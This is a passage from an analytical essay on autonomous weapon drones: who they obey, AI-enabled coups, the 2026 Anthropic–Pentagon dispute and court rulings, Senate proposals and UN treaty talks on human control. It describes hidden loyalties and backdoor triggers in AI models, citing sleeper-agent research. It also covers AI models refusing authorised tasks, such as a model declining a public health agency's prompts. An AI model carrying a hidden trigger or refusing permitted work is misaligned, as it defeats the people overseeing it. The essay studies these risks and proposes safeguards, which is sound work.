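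No armed force appears to have published a test of this kind. The most famous military example, Colonel Hamilton's drone that attacked its operator, was only a thought experiment, according to the correction preserved by Willison. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret, and they would have good reasons not to tell an enemy how often a recall fails or which forged orders work. But legislators and allied governments could see the results in confidence. Until somebody outside the programme has seen them, a defence ministry's assurance that its drones will always obey a recall has no public evidence behind it.

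## Whom the drones would obey within a state

Even if a defence ministry could prove that its drones always obey, someone would still have to decide whose orders they follow. A drone that never refuses an order will attack its own country's parliament if the order comes with the right cryptographic key. Human soldiers sometimes refuse such orders, so replacing them with drones could leave citizens less protected from their government, even if it gives the government firmer control of its weapons.

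### Soldiers' refusal as a check on rulers

A ruler who wants to take power illegally has usually needed many people to carry guns, guard prisoners and block roads. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners attempting a coup wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed after three days.

If a ruler needs 20 army units to seize a capital, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If one crew can direct 20 groups of drones instead, the ruler needs only that crew, which has a 90% chance of obeying. Real refusals aren't independent, because soldiers watch what other units do. One refusal can set off others, but a unit that sees everyone else obeying may go along.

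In a 2013 talk, *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot*, the novelist Daniel Suarez warned that weapons able to kill without a human decision would let a few people concentrate great power. He said they would weaken the checks between a government and its people, and between the branches of government. He wanted laws to ban such weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a similar fear but doesn't want a ban. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) reports that he has warned of drone swarms that could form an unbeatable army or trail every civilian. In a January 2026 essay, he called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, as Judge Rita Lin noted in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In a statement that February, Anthropic objected that fully autonomous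 weapons lack the judgment of trained troops and that the safeguards they need don't exist yet, but it didn't reject the weapons on principle.

### How much protection soldiers give

Armies have often obeyed unlawful orders. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, so his superiors replaced him. Other officers led the same army into the city, and soldiers killed at least several hundred people. Soldiers also commit atrocities without orders, which a drone with a narrow list of targets would not do.

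Disobedience can harm an elected government too. Most coups come from within the armed forces, and a general could not use drones to start one if they accepted orders only from the lawful chain of command. But those drones would not protect the country if the government itself abused its power. Whether obedient drones make a coup more or less likely therefore depends on who wants to carry it out.

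Remotely piloted drones have already reduced the number of people a ruler needs, but their pilots can still refuse orders. If each operator flies one drone, keeping 1,000 in the air takes 1,000 people, any of whom might see a crowd on the screen and decline to attack it. If one person could direct 200 drones, as Chinese state television claimed after one test, five people would be enough, and they might not see the crowd.

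Ground crews could still stop reusable drones by refusing to refuel or rearm them. They would have far less influence over one-way drones stored with their warheads fitted, because these need no rearming and a coup may be over in hours. Governing afterwards would be harder than seizing power, because drones can't collect taxes or run a railway. The new rulers would still need officials to cooperate, unless machines could do the officials' work as well.

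### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It describes three ways this might happen.

A head of state or military commander could replace people with AI systems loyal only to them. In a drone force without planning software, loyalty would be little more than the list of keys that the drones accept. A president might order that the drones take commands directly from his office, and say this allows a faster response to an attack. The drones would then keep operating even if every general refused to help him. This method needs the least advanced technology but is the easiest to notice, because somebody has to rewrite the command arrangements.

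A developer could instead build in a hidden loyalty. The drones would pass their tests and behave normally until they received a secret signal. Even a simple image classifier could contain something like this, if its developer had trained it to ignore any vehicle with a certain pattern on its roof. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that standard safety training can fail to remove hidden behaviour from language models. The models in the study had been trained to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024.

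Testers are unlikely to find such a signal by chance. If it were a 64-bit code, trying every possible value at a million a second would take more than 580,000 years.

In the remaining route that Davidson and colleagues describe, a few officials or executives have sole access to the most capable AI. They could use it to plan, persuade, design weapons and break into computer networks until they could take command of the armed forces. Unlike outsiders who steal a key, they would start with lawful access to the AI.

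The study is an argument about AI that doesn't exist yet, and no known coup has relied on autonomous drones. But a state could automate its drone force long before its ministries, so the president in the first example would not have to wait for the AI that the study describes. He would still have to persuade the rest of the state to work for him.

### Weapons that refuse unlawful orders

Engineers could try to restore the check that soldiers provide by building drones that refuse unlawful orders. If the defence ministry writes the rules for refusing, the officials those rules are meant to restrain can remove them in a software update. If the supplier writes them, a private company decides part of what an elected government may order. A legislature could set the rules in public, but engineers would still have to turn them into code or training data.

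The software would also lack much of the information it needs to judge whether an order is lawful. An order to fire on a building may be lawful if enemy troops are inside but a crime if they left an hour ago. The legality of a president's order may depend on whether parliament has extended a state of emergency, or on who won a disputed election. A drone can't establish such things from its camera, and plotters could feed it false reports.

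When unlawful orders are rare, most of the orders that software refuses can be lawful, just as most of the vehicles it identifies as tanks can be civilian when tanks are rare. Suppose that 1 attack order in 10,000 is unlawful, and that the software refuses 90% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones. Over 10,000 orders, it would make about 100 mistaken refusals and 0.9 correct ones, so more than 99% of its refusals would be wrong. Commanders would soon demand a way to override it, which a commander planning a coup could also use.

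Drones would make fewer mistakes under a narrower rule. They might, for example, refuse to attack anywhere in the capital unless a second authority had also approved. Engineers could test that rule thoroughly, because it depends on a position rather than a legal judgment. It would still be vulnerable to errors in the drone's estimated position, and any delay in getting the second approval would help an invader who had reached the capital. Ukraine could hardly accept a rule against attacks within its own borders, because it is fighting there.

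Any rules that let a drone refuse unlawful orders should apply only to orders to attack. If a drone wrongly refuses to attack, the commander can still use another weapon. But if it can reject a recall as unlawful, it may kill people the government has decided to spare.

A government would, by design, not fully control such drones. That is not necessarily a defect, since many armed forces already require soldiers to refuse clearly unlawful orders. But AI models currently refuse unreliably, especially when they control a machine, as Sun and colleagues found.

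### Suppliers as a second centre of control

A government that buys drones also depends on the companies that keep them working. A supplier that can install software updates can change what a drone recognises or which orders it accepts, and a supplier that provides the communications can switch them off. Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had refused a request to extend SpaceX's Starlink service to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. SpaceX has also cut off Russian troops' unauthorised terminals, so it has limited what both armies could do, although neither commands it.

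Usage terms, which list what customers may not do with a product, give a supplier less power. The product still works when a customer breaks them, and the supplier may never find out. Anthropic's usage terms for the Pentagon led in 2026 to the most serious dispute so far between a government and an AI supplier over autonomous weapons.

### How the Anthropic dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to Lin's order, the terms that applied to the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security risk at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

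That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept those two but gave up most of the others. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic replied that these threats were contradictory, because the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that Claude was essential. It refused, but offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

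More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In early March he formally designated Anthropic under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei about contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

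### Reliability and the right to decide

Anthropic based its position on autonomous weapons mainly on reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company set its limits because of what it knew about how its models behave and fail. Anthropic also said it had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them reliable enough, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

Michael gave the Pentagon's side in an interview with Pirate Wires (2026). He described hundreds of drones descending on a base at night, when only an automated laser could respond in time. He also described a barrage of hypersonic missiles that left 90 seconds to act. He said Anthropic agreed to an exception for the drone attack and was open to one for the missile attack. He also said nobody could list in advance every exception a department of three million people might need.

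Michael's examples show why an army might want automation even if it sometimes fails, since doing nothing would let the missiles through. Both examples concern defensive weapons like the Phalanx gun, so they are weaker support for using Claude to choose targets in a town. An exception for defence against missiles and drones would have covered them.

The Pentagon also denied wanting what Anthropic feared, autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as its spokesman, Sean Parnell, put it in February, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The denial is hard to judge, because someone who sets an area and launches a drone is also involved. Pirate Wires reported that Michael did not deny that the Pentagon wanted autonomous weapons.

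The two sides were further apart on who should decide. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had asked officials to call them whenever they needed an exception, and that this would be absurd with missiles 90 seconds away. Anthropic called that account "patently false". Michael also claimed that an Anthropic executive asked a contractor how the military had used Claude after the American raid that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and implied that the company might withdraw it. Anthropic denied this too, and Lin's order treats it as undisputed that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use.

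Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of a product those operations depend on. This is a good reason to deny a supplier any power to interrupt an operation, because elected leaders, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters. But Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It claimed only the right to decline to sell its product for two purposes.

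If a company refuses to sell, the government stays in control as long as it can buy something similar elsewhere. If only one company makes a good enough model, that company comes much closer to having a veto. The six-month phase-out suggests that replacing Claude was inconvenient, but Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other suppliers.

"All lawful uses" also limits the Pentagon less than it may seem. No American law bans autonomous weapons as a class, and many of the detailed rules are in a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

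### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts because Hegseth had made them under separate laws. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to do the same. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported the court's view that Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while the military needed AI during an active conflict.

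On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond. She also held that the law Hegseth used covers sabotage by an adversary, not a company openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, which was the Pentagon's main fear. But she found that once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't view its prompts, alter it or shut it down. To update a model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its contractors test before use. The government then dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It also conceded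 that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the company's motives didn't matter. It accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas also took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model would shut down and cause an operation to fail.

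The rulings differ partly because the laws do, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

| Point | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why Hegseth acted | To retaliate for criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
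| Procedures the Pentagon skipped | Serious errors | Harmless errors |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The courts looked at different ways a supplier can influence a weapon. Lin emphasised that Anthropic could not reach a model after delivery. The D.C. Circuit considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could supply new versions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Whatever one thinks of the designation, the appeals court's point is important for drones because a refusal trained into the software needs no communications link and would therefore work under jamming.

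In one modest precedent, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, in 2025. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin's order records no sign that the agency suspected malice. A drone crew under attack couldn't wait for a fix as a public health agency can. But any supplier's model could fail in the same way, which is a reason to test a model before relying on it, as the Pentagon already does.

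The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their military work, but doesn't exclude Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. It argued that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

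### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon set a similar limit on weapons but relied on different means.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing of autonomous weapons, by the company's account |
| Standard for human involvement | Set by the company's usage terms | What law or Pentagon policy requires |
| Means of enforcement | Contract only | Models kept in the cloud, with classifiers that check their use |

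OpenAI's terms give the Pentagon more freedom on human involvement. If the Pentagon changes its policy to require less human involvement, the terms may require less too. Duncan reported that OpenAI, in principles published in August 2026, declined to support weapons that apply force unless people have properly authorised this and set limits on how the weapons operate. OpenAI's wording, "appropriate levels of human authorization", is about as vague as the US directive's standard of human judgment. A drone sent to search a set area for an hour would arguably meet the requirement for "human-defined operational parameters".

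Amodei told his staff that the protections in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", according to a leaked memo described in Lin's order. OpenAI had just won the business that Anthropic had lost, and his criticism isn't entirely fair. A company that runs classifiers on a cloud service may be able to detect a forbidden use, which Anthropic could not do with the models it had handed over. For the same reason, OpenAI might be more able to interrupt a military customer than Anthropic was. The Pentagon seems to have objected more to a supplier claiming the right to set limits on use than to a supplier having the technical power to interrupt it.

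### Dividing authority and keeping records

A state can make unlawful use of its drones harder by requiring several people to agree before the drones will fly armed. This doesn't depend on software that can judge whether an order is lawful. American nuclear missile crews already need two officers to act together. For drones, engineers could split a cryptographic key among five people so that any three together could release the weapons.

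Suppose each of the five keyholders has an independent 10% chance of going along with an unlawful order. The chance that at least three do so is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single commander. The arrangement also works when some keyholders are absent. If each has an independent 90% chance of being reachable, at least three will be available 99% of the time. These benefits largely disappear if one leader appoints all five, or if a technician can load software that bypasses the keys.

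Three people can't approve every shot at an incoming missile, but they could authorise a group of drones to operate in a set area for a limited period. This would leave crews free to fight while making it hard for one person to send the whole force somewhere new.

Logs can show afterwards who gave an order and what the software did with it. Drones often destroy their own records when they explode, so the command post should keep signed copies of every order, and a body outside the chain of command should hold duplicates. Recording why the software chose a target is harder. Army Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that the ethicist and former officer Joseph Chapa told a congressional commission in September 2026 that small changes in input can substantially change such systems' output, and that a complex system's recommendation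 can be difficult to reconstruct.

A log also helps only if someone investigates what it records. Army Times reported that the Pentagon's inspector general had found serious gaps in its programme for reducing civilian harm, including staff losses and a senior committee that had stopped meeting. After a successful coup, the people named in the logs might control the investigators.

Independent inspectors could examine the software before the army installs it, then compare cryptographic fingerprints to check that each drone runs the version they examined. They could find an unauthorised key fairly easily, but they probably could not rule out a hidden loyalty in a large model, because nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its internal numbers. Michael likewise warned in his memorandum of hidden biases and backdoors in Claude. Since the government accepts that other models are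 equally opaque, it has as much reason to inspect them. Davidson and colleagues also recommend buying critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised product can't control the whole force.

### The Senate's proposals

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put some of these safeguards into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also make the directive's review process law, create a database of failures and near misses, and ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

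The text mostly follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes much of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Kelly wanted people to keep authority over lethal force. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced separate proposals. The committee rejected the strictest limits, proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, and left out her ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize" its use of autonomous systems.

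These rules would help a commander stop a faulty drone and an investigator find out what went wrong, but they would do less to prevent a coup. None of the requirements the Arms Control Association lists specifies how many people must agree before the drones attack, so a force under one person's command could comply with all of them. The draft's protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in the rival Democratic bills. Even the testing rules may be hard to enforce, since the Pentagon's budget request would cut the responsible office's funding by two-thirds.

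The proposals had not become law by mid-November. Truthout's *Democratic Lawmakers Demand Removal of Provisions Deepening US-Israel Military Ties* reported that the House and Senate still had to reconcile their versions of the defence bill, and it is unclear how many of the committee's rules on autonomous weapons will survive.

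## Whether states can hold each other to human control

The Senate's proposals would bind only American forces. If an enemy's drones attack without human approval, an army that requires a person to approve each attack may lose to them. Two governments that would both prefer to keep human control could therefore give it up, because each expects the other to do so first.

### The incentive to remove people

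Suppose two hostile states each choose whether to involve a person in every decision to attack or let their drones decide alone. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

| | State B keeps a person in each decision | State B's drones decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| State A keeps a person in each decision | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| State A's drones decide alone | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

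A does better by removing people from its decisions, whether B keeps people in its own (5 rather than 3) or removes them (1 rather than 0). B can reason the same way, so both states remove people and end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The front in Ukraine has some of these features, because heavy jamming puts a drone that must wait for permission at a serious disadvantage. Where jamming is light, the drone may lose only a few seconds by waiting, so a state gains much less by removing people from the decision.

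Frequent errors would change the result. If autonomous drones attacked their own side often enough to lower the payoff of the state using them by 3 points, A would get 2 by removing people and 3 by keeping them when B kept them. When B removed them, A would get −2 by removing them and 0 by keeping them. Both states would therefore keep them even without a treaty. But only errors that hurt the state using the drones have this effect, and a government that cares little about civilians on the other side may tolerate many errors that harm them.

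Rules that each side could check would also help. If a state lost 4 points whenever inspectors caught it breaking an agreement, it would gain by cheating on a rival that complied only if inspectors caught fewer than half of all violations. If they caught one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 20 points to deter cheating.

The penalty for cheating might be that the rival removes human control too. If the states receive these payoffs every year, a cheat gains 2 extra points a year until its rival finds out, and then loses 2 a year. A state that cheated secretly for five years would gain overall unless the rivalry lasted at least five more years.

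The table also assumes that both governments prefer mutual restraint, which may not be true of Russia. In September 2026 its delegate told a UN meeting that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript. If Russia believes this, it might give up human control of its weapons even if it knew that nobody else would, and it would gain little from an agreement.

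### The experts' text of September 2026

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In early September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the convention's expert group agreed on a non-binding text. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that these weapons are used lawfully. It also requires that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

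The word order in "control and human judgment" was a compromise. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), several states had pressed in March for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. In another unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel objected that pairing the words this way suggested continuous supervision, when people might instead exercise judgment through a weapon's design, mission planning and activation.

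The ICRC wants strict rules but agreed with part of this. It told the group that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. Singapore opposed a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgment for as long as a weapon is operating. It argued that nobody could intervene meaningfully when air defences have only seconds to respond. The proposal would have ruled out drones that can't be recalled, and the chair's account of the final text includes nothing like it.

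States also disagreed about how binding the remaining limits should be. The ICRC called the draft's limits on matters such as area and duration a minimum for every autonomous weapon, but noted that the draft set no maximum area or duration. Canada did not regard the limits as obligations that must all be met together. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional. On the loosest reading, a commander could send a drone without a receiver over a town for an hour and claim to have indirect control of it.

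According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), states including Russia and the United States also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, and weapons' design and development from the final text. Predictability matters most for control, because a crew that can't predict what a drone will do can't limit its effects by choosing where to send it. The ICRC (2026) likewise considers adequate predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control.

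France wanted more work on legal reviews of modified weapons and on limiting a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. Without such limits, a planning model that directed the drones might widen the search area its commander had set.

### The November conference

Before the convention's review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit machines from killing without human control or accountability, AP reported. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. By November, about 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

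*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites reports by Politico and NPR that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. Delegates got around this by meeting informally. Before dawn on 21 November, they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, with experts reporting back in 2028. The conference president said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may recommend a binding protocol, but any party could still block it.

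Russia said in September that existing law fully covers these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States praised the September text's treatment of human judgment and asked for several more years of expert work and for states to share their national practices voluntarily. In November, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR.

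China's delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" under the convention and a mandate that everyone could accept. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the Guardian, listed China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. This is weak evidence of what China would sign, because China risks little by supporting a protocol while Russia is blocking one.

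The ICRC said it "regrets" the outcome and called for a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, according to A News. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, told reporters that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

Supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto, backed a call for negotiations. But Russia, the United States and China never joined the cluster munitions treaty and might well stay out of a new one. A country that joined could end up with the 0 in the table if it had to fight one that hadn't. South Africa wants binding negotiations but cautioned against leaving the CCW, because it brings together states with different security interests.

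An outside treaty could still change what its members buy, build and allow on their territory. It would do much less to restrain the armies most likely to use these drones on a large scale.

### Why compliance is hard to check

Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite photographs, but they can't tell from a photograph of a drone whether its software requires a person to approve each attack. The same airframe, camera and computer can run either kind of program. An army could show inspectors a drone that requires approval, then load different software after they left.

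The number of drones is a smaller problem. If 5% of a large force carried forbidden software, inspectors who examined 60 drones at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that carried it. This works only if the army can't change the software before or after the inspection.

Watching drones in combat also may not show whether a person chose the target. If a drone loses its link and still hits a tank, the operator may have marked that tank ten seconds earlier, or the software may have picked it. Investigators could tell what the Zaporizhzhia drones were looking for because the computers in the wreckage were unencrypted. An army that wanted to hide a violation could encrypt its drones' computers.

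A drone's missing hardware can be better evidence of a lack of human control than its software. A drone with no antenna or cable can't receive an operator's permission to strike, so a treaty could require every target-seeking drone to carry a receiver, and investigators could look for one in the wreckage. The receiver would not prove that the software followed commands, but it would at least make it possible to recall the drone.

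The expert group's focus on what a weapon can do has a similar practical advantage, because inspectors would only have to prove that a drone had an autonomous mode, not that an army had used it. It is less clear how inspectors should treat drones that a software update could make autonomous, since counting them all as autonomous weapons could include much of what armies now fly.

### Remedies that might work between rivals

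Secure logs could help a state show that a person had approved an attack. The command post could sign and time each approval and add a cryptographic fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so that changing an old entry would change all the later fingerprints. The state could send the latest fingerprint to a neutral body each day without revealing its operations. After a disputed strike, it could disclose the relevant entry and prove that nobody had rewritten it.

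Such a log could also show that human control was only nominal, for example if one officer had approved 20 attacks in 12 seconds. But it can't show that the officer looked at the targets, and a state could keep some drones off the log. Logs are therefore more useful to a government that wants to prove it complied than to one trying to catch another state cheating.

Inspecting software would provide stronger evidence, but few armies would let a rival do it. A rival that saw the target list and training data would know which decoys to build. Turkey said in September that nothing in the experts' text should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. A neutral laboratory could examine the code without showing it to the rival, but the army could still install another version before a battle.

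Limits on types of target are easier to check because outsiders can often see what a drone hit. The ICRC (2026) proposed restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house or a petrol station can become a lawful target because of how people use it, but a camera can't reliably detect that use. The rule therefore suits what image classifiers can do. It would probably have forbidden sending self-targeting drones to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

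A state accused of breaking this rule could claim that a person had chosen the target, or that the drone had malfunctioned. Either excuse would become less believable if dozens of drones hit petrol stations. The rule also restricts armies less than a ban on all autonomous attacks would, because they could still send drones to hunt tanks. This would lower the 5 for cheating in the table and make agreement more likely.

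The ICRC also proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. This would protect civilians whom the software mistakes for soldiers. It would also protect soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, because a classifier may not recognise that they are. Inspectors would find it harder to check compliance with this ban by reading the code, because a drone needs to recognise people to spare them. Changing one rule could make the detector that aborts an attack near people start an attack on them instead.

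Even so, the proposed limits on targets look more promising than a general duty of human control. Repeated violations of those limits leave visible evidence, whereas compliance with a duty of control depends on what a computer did internally or what an officer was thinking. Neither limit would ensure that anyone could recall the drone.

### Armed groups and export controls

Treaties between states put little direct pressure on armed groups, which have no embassies to close and may not care about their reputations. The ICRC's 2025 speech *Preserving human control over the use of force* asked what the spread of autonomous weapons to such groups would mean for security and human rights. The documented uses of self-targeting drones have mostly involved states, so the danger from armed groups is easier to establish from the price of the parts than from past attacks.

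A group could buy 100 of the $249 Jetson Orin computers used at Zaporizhzhia for about $25,000, and object detectors such as YOLOv5 are free. The group would still need aircraft, explosives, suitable training images and someone able to make the parts work together. It would also need a reason to use autonomous drones, since an ordinary remotely piloted drone is simpler and works well against a target without jammers.

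Existing export controls were designed for technology other than small autonomous drones. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which 35 governments follow, is strictest about systems that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. A V2U drone can fly only about 60 km and carries far less than 500 kg. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 participating states, covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members added surveillance software and intrusion tools to the controls in 2013. However, Hindustan Times reported that neither regime covers autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it.

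Governments could add both to the lists, but Russia belongs to both regimes and could block the change, because they make decisions by consensus. Separate national controls would also be hard to enforce. Nvidia told the New York Times that it doesn't sell Jetson modules in Russia, but acknowledged that resellers offer them. If resellers handled 100,000 modules a year, a group that wanted 100 would need only one in a thousand. Software is even harder to control, because anyone who has downloaded a detector can copy it.

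Controls on chips could still slow an army that needs tens of thousands of identical computers, since bulk orders are easier to notice. Against a small group, governments would probably do better to focus on explosives and detonators, which have fewer civilian buyers and already require licences in most countries.

### Drones that a government did not build

A government that imports drones can make its purchase conditional on a receiver, its own cryptographic keys, and the right to test every update before installing it. If the supplier refuses, the government can buy something else or do without.

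A government has much less control over drones that someone else launches at it than over its own. Jamming may not stop a drone that has no control link and steers by camera. The government can shoot drones down, put nets over likely targets, or disguise the objects that the software is looking for. It can prosecute the people who launched them if it can find them, but a drone made from consumer parts that sends no radio signals may leave little evidence of who launched it.

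If the attackers belong to another state, the government can negotiate over when they launch drones, even if nobody can recall those already in the air. A V2U can fly for up to an hour, so a ceasefire due to begin at noon would require the other side to launch its last one by 11 a.m. For an aircraft that can search for 20 hours, the last launch would have to be by 4 p.m. the day before.
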